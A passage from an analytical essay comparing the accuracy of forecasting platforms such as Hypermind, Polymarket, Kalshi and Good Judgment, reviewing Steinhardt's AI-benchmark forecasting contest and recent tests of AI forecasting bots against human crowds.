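| Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.151 |

Servan-Schreiber calls the comparison suggestive and concludes only that Hypermind is very likely "in the same ballpark". He adds that a conclusive test would need identically worded questions sampled at the same times. He is right to be cautious, because the questions come from different years and have different horizons, and the correction for topics relies on tiny samples. Economics made up only 7% of the Kalshi markets, or about 13 of them, but counts for 21% of Kalshi's adjusted score. Some of the differences work against Hypermind, since the halfway point of a two-year market comes a year before the answer is known.

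The scoring method makes Hypermind look better than it should, though. To match the others' yes-or-no contracts, Servan-Schreiber scored each outcome of a multi-outcome market as a separate yes-or-no question. This lowers the average score, because most candidates in a long list are easy to rule out. For example, a forecaster who knows nothing about a ten-candidate race might give each candidate a 10% chance. The winner adds 0.81 and the nine losers add 0.01 each, so the average is 0.09. On a two-way question, an equally uninformed forecaster would give each outcome 50% and score 0.25.

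We can roughly correct for this. Hypermind's 1,141 markets had 3,371 outcomes, and if each outcome counts equally, chance would score about 0.20 rather than 0.25. Hypermind's 0.119 is then about 39% better than chance. If the rivals' contracts were plain two-way questions, Polymarket's adjusted score is 38% better than chance and Kalshi's is 40% better. Hypermind's apparent lead disappears, and the platforms are about equal, as Servan-Schreiber claims. Hypermind would keep some of its lead if his average gave each market equal weight, or if many of the rivals' contracts also came from long lists of candidates.

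For calibration, he used far more of the rivals' markets, 9,222 from Polymarket and 347,373 from Kalshi. The average errors at the halfway point were 1.8 percentage points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. But 88% of Kalshi's markets were priced between 45% and 50%, mostly short-term contracts designed to be near toss-ups. Polymarket had a smaller cluster in the same range. Without these clusters, Kalshi's error falls to 0.7 points, Polymarket's rises to 2.6 and Hypermind's stays at 1.8.

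Servan-Schreiber argues that this does not show that Kalshi is better calibrated. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so Hypermind's figure, which comes from a smaller sample, is about ten times as noisy as Kalshi's. He finds that Hypermind's error is within its margin of error, so Hypermind can't be distinguished from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The rivals' errors, he says, are too large for their sample sizes to be due to chance, and so are "statistically real".

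The statistics are correct, but they don't favor Hypermind. A small sample makes miscalibration harder to detect without making it less likely. Hypermind had only 82 outcomes priced between 45% and 50%, so luck alone would typically move the observed frequency by five or six points. A platform with fifty markets would pass this test almost regardless of how badly it was calibrated. Hypermind's true error could be close to zero or a point or two, whereas we know with some confidence that Kalshi's is small.

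So the report makes a large disadvantage for play money unlikely on the sort of political question Hypermind lists, though it doesn't prove parity. Some evidence from Polymarket fits this. In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) found that traders tend to put their winnings into the kinds of market they already trade in, so a lucky election bet can send extra money into, say, weather markets for reasons unrelated to the weather. Decker found that this extra money didn't change prices in the short run, and therefore didn't change accuracy.

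That supports Servan-Schreiber's view that size and liquidity don't make a market accurate. It doesn't show what would happen with no money at stake. Decker also thinks it possible, even probable, that the prospect of a bigger market leads people to invest in better forecasting methods.

### Good Judgment

Hypermind's other natural rival is Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts from a panel of superforecasters. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Chris Karvetski compared the panel's and Polymarket's forecasts of whether the American, European, British and Japanese central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates at 25 meetings. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159, where lower is better. The superforecasters were ahead on 76% of days. With each meeting counted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126.

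Karvetski works for Good Judgment, but he compared forecasts on the same questions and days, which Servan-Schreiber couldn't do. The weakness is that the 1,756 daily forecasts cover only 25 meeting outcomes, and forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are nearly identical.

The two comparisons don't establish that superforecasters beat Hypermind, even though superforecasters beat Polymarket in one and Hypermind tied with Polymarket in the other. Karvetski's result covers interest rates, while Servan-Schreiber's covers mostly elections and geopolitics, with different questions for each platform. A panel that forecasts central bank decisions well may have no such edge on a coup or a ceasefire. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because Karvetski scored three outcomes together, while Servan-Schreiber's 0.119 comes from scoring each outcome separately.

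The closest thing to a test of a market like Hypermind's against Good Judgment on geopolitics comes from a Swiss university. For *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran a market with about 300 traders at a time in 2023 and 2024. They compared it with Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, another public prediction poll, on about 25 similar questions. The market was more accurate, with a single-term Brier score of 0.046 against 0.073. They call it a real-money market, but they gave each trader the starting €10, so nobody had to risk their own money. In that respect it resembles Hypermind more than Polymarket.

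The result is fragile because about a quarter of the questions concerned one Argentine presidential election, the wording and deadlines didn't always match, and the comparison used a single early date for most questions. Strijbis and colleagues themselves advise against reading too much into it. It is still a useful counterweight to the Good Judgment Project's finding that polls with a good algorithm beat markets.

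Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Hypermind with Good Judgment on a broad set of geopolitical questions. The only direct comparison covers the 2016 American election, and it involved Good Judgment's public crowd, not its superforecasters. Hypermind's trades are public and Good Judgment Open displays its crowd's forecasts, so a researcher who found enough matching questions could at least determine which of those two crowds is more accurate.

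## Forecasts of AI progress, and AI as a forecaster

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind to forecast how fast AI would improve. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, funded the forecasts. Steinhardt guesses that he would have hired Good Judgment if he hadn't hired Hypermind.

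One of the tests, MATH, consists of hard high-school competition problems. The best system scored 6.9% on it when the contest began, and the test's creators had written that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with questions from high-school, college and professional exams. The other two tests measured how well systems recognize actions in videos (Something Something v2) and classify images subtly altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10).

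| Test | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The crowd did reasonably well on the last two, though robustness to altered images improved more slowly than it expected. The MATH and MMLU results were both above its 90% intervals, far into the upper tail of its forecasts. For MATH, the crowd had forecast scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast was wildly optimistic, but AI systems almost reached it three years early.

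For the 2023 round, Hypermind took forecasts until mid-August 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell within the crowd's range, but the MMLU result, 86.4%, was far above it. The crowd's median for MMLU had been 72.5% in July, and Steinhardt had said publicly that this looked too low, because he calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. His own forecasts came from a one-hour exercise with his research group, which he describes in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He made them a month before Hypermind's deadline, and both results fell well within his range.

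Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus, the public prediction poll, at the top, followed by AI experts, then superforecasters, then Hypermind. The placing of the experts and superforecasters is shaky because their forecasts came from a tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt judged them partly by how far they were from Metaculus's latest forecast for 2024, even though Metaculus was also being ranked. Hypermind came last mainly because of its MMLU forecast. Steinhardt thought it had done better on MATH, because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

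Nobody seems to have published scores for the 2024 and 2025 rounds. But the crowd's original MATH forecasts for those years were too low, because the record had already passed both by June 2023, and a record can't fall. By 2025 the best models scored over 97% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the test.

### Why the crowd was wrong

Hypermind's interface may be partly to blame, because it capped how wide a forecast could be, which would have made the crowd's ranges too narrow. But the cap doesn't explain why the middle of the MATH forecast was 38 points too low. Eli Lifland, a contest participant with a strong general forecasting record, saw a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the cap. He saw a 40% chance that wider forecasts would have included the MMLU result.

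The prizes were also small. Split among 60 or 70 participants, they came to about $20 per person per question, so people may not have tried very hard. One participant recalled that the platform displayed the current score next to each question, and suspected that this led uninformed forecasters to make lower forecasts. He had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, so he stayed out of that question. This left the crowd without its best-informed member on the question it got most wrong that year. He also asked whether some of the 2023 forecasts were left over from the year before. If Hypermind kept only the most recent forecasts, as it normally does, few of the old ones would have counted.

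The crowd's miss on MATH in 2022 was partly bad luck. The record score on June 30, 2022 settled the forecasts, and Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% that same day. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the crowd's 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high, and its 21% forecast for the following year would have been far too low. So we shouldn't make too much of the size of the 2022 miss. Timing doesn't explain the crowd's errors on MMLU, where it badly underestimated progress two years running.

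Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, provides the best evidence that the problem went beyond Hypermind. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, using software that let them enter a probability distribution of any shape. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% by then, but it passed that level four years early.

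At first Steinhardt thought most AI researchers would have done even worse than Hypermind's crowd. He changed his mind after the 2023 results, in which the experts in Karger's tournament looked better than the superforecasters. He suggested that his earlier impression came from casual conversations, whereas the experts in the tournament had thought about numbers and stood to earn a small reward for being right. He also came to think that the forecasters Hypermind supplied were not especially good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough.

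Servan-Schreiber doesn't appear to have commented publicly on these results or on how crowds should forecast unprecedented events. Hypermind's list of research publications doesn't include the contest.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. Suppose every forecaster's estimate is wrong by a shared amount *b*, plus an individual error that is independent of everyone else's, averages zero and has variance *s*². The average of *n* forecasts then has an expected squared error of

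*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Adding forecasters shrinks the second part of this sum but not the first. If the crowd's shared error on MATH was 37.6 points and individual errors were typically 10 points (an invented figure), a single forecaster would typically have missed by 38.9 points, and the average of 65 forecasters by 37.6.

Giving some forecasters more weight helps only if they have a smaller error than the others and their past record shows who they are. Hypermind's records come mostly from elections and geopolitics. By Servan-Schreiber's count, science, technology and health together make up only 4% of its markets, or about 45. A trader may have become a champion by learning that governments usually survive and treaties usually stall. Expecting so little change could be a mistake when AI test scores jump by 40 points in a day, and giving that trader more weight would then make the crowd's forecast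 worse.

Extremizing relies on forecasters having different pieces of evidence, each pointing the same way. In this contest most of them were probably looking at the same low score and the same slow trend. Suppose such a crowd gives a 10% chance that a score will pass some threshold. With *a* = 2, extremizing lowers this to about 1.2%. If the score does pass the threshold, the Brier score rises from 1.62 to 1.95, close to the worst possible. (It isn't clear whether Hypermind extremized the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest, which were ranges of scores and not yes-or-no probabilities.)

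In 2021, there would have been little basis for an algorithm trained on past AI forecasts to raise Hypermind's forecasts of AI progress. Open Philanthropy describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland's review of his own forecasts, one reply cited that analysis as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from MATH and MMLU alone.

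Looking at how scores had changed on other tests might have helped. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A forecaster who knew of a few such cases could reasonably have kept a low central estimate for MATH while giving a much higher probability to a sudden jump.

### How forecasters have done since

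Forecasts of AI test scores have improved, at least among people who follow the subject closely. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Score or value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
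| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These medians are not weighted by track record. They are much closer to the actual results than Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were, but OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who answered after that had already seen a large part of the year's progress.

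They did less well on what AI would do in the world. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.52, no better than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the biological risk was a surprise, because many respondents had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to non-experts.

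Another panel has forecast much further ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Its experts disagreed widely, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the great majority of their forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is close.

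In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, hired Hypermind to estimate the chances of various benefits and risks from AI by 2030. Minutes published by the OECD (2024) describe an experimental exercise that would compare AI experts with "superforecasters" who had good records but weren't necessarily AI experts. Hypermind's *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence* says the published results combined forecasts from its champions and its own "forecasting machine". Comparing the champions with specialists was a sensible precaution after Steinhardt's contest, but most of those forecasts won't resolve for several years.

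### Have AI systems matched wise crowds?

Servan-Schreiber now has a lot of confidence in AI forecasting. "AI bots have reached the accuracy of wise human crowds," he writes in his Bloomberg article, adding that well-organized crowds of language models can produce probabilities in minutes. He co-founded The Forecasting Machine, which sells such forecasts. In support, he quotes Rafał Kierzenkowski, who heads the OECD unit that hired Hypermind in 2024.

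Whether he is right depends on which crowd he means. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, pooled the forecasts of twelve language models. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the pool's accuracy over a three-month tournament was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters, an early sign that pooling works for machines too. Opinions still differed widely on when AI would match the best human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, mentions that the election forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

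The most useful recent test comes from Metaculus, which gave the same 99 questions to ten of its professional forecasters and to bots in early 2026. It took the ten bots that had done best on other questions and pooled their forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and did the same for the professionals. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the bots' score relative to the professionals' as

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

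where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. The bots' average was −1.25, which means that they typically gave the right answer a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20, or about 18% lower. The new gap could easily be due to chance, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 2.4. The improvement over 2025 is much too large to dismiss in the same way, although the questions were different.

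Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Pooling therefore helped the bots more than it helped the professionals, which supports Servan-Schreiber's emphasis on organizing the machines. But accuracy leveled off with teams of up to ten bots and then began to fall, probably in part because larger teams included weaker bots.

Similar bots may share errors, as Hypermind's crowd did. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI agents on forecasts of all 104 matches, made before kickoff. The agents picked the same result as most likely in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Some of that agreement reflects obvious favorites, on which four human experts would also agree. Still, averaging can improve accuracy less for four agents this similar than for four people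 who disagree.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, makes a stronger case for AI forecasters. In the most recent Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Preseen's founder says his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such profits don't require better judgment, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts, which no person has time to do. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best bots and the best humans are too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere. It also reports that by May 2026 ordinary models, without special forecasting software, were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's whole crowd.

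Good Judgment disputes any claim that AI has caught up with its superforecasters. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, points out that Metaculus's professionals aren't Good Judgment superforecasters, who work in teams. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the only public ranking that includes superforecasters, but they answered their questions in 2024, and today's models answer different ones. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to a contest on identical questions and says none has accepted.

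Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that half of a model's score comes from questions about data series such as temperatures and share prices, which suit machines. The other half comes from questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and polls. On those, superforecasters scored 80.3 in April 2026 (a single-term Brier score of about 0.039) and the best AI system scored 75.8 (about 0.059). A perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% earns 50. Some models had also copied the market prices they were shown. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. A system that does this will match the crowd, but it needs a crowd forecast to copy.

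Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has as much at stake as Servan-Schreiber. If the ranking can't show that AI has caught up because the two sides answered different questions, as Good Judgment objects, then it can't firmly show that superforecasters are 4.5 points ahead either. However, the superforecasters' score probably understates what they can do, because they answered many questions in little time and without working in teams.

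Servan-Schreiber's sentence is therefore about right for a large public crowd like Metaculus's. For small teams of the best forecasters, the Metaculus test suggests any remaining gap between them and the bots is small, and newer models have since overtaken the ones those bots used. None of these tests included The Forecasting Machine or Hypermind's champions. Hypermind's *The Forecasting Machine* promises "quality forecasting at scale" but gives no scores.

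These tests also don't show whether AI systems would avoid the mistake that Hypermind's crowd made about MATH and MMLU, because most of their questions are about the next few weeks or months, where past data are a good guide. *Astral Codex Ten* asked two AI forecasters about an unprecedented event, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. Its author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside what these systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his views.
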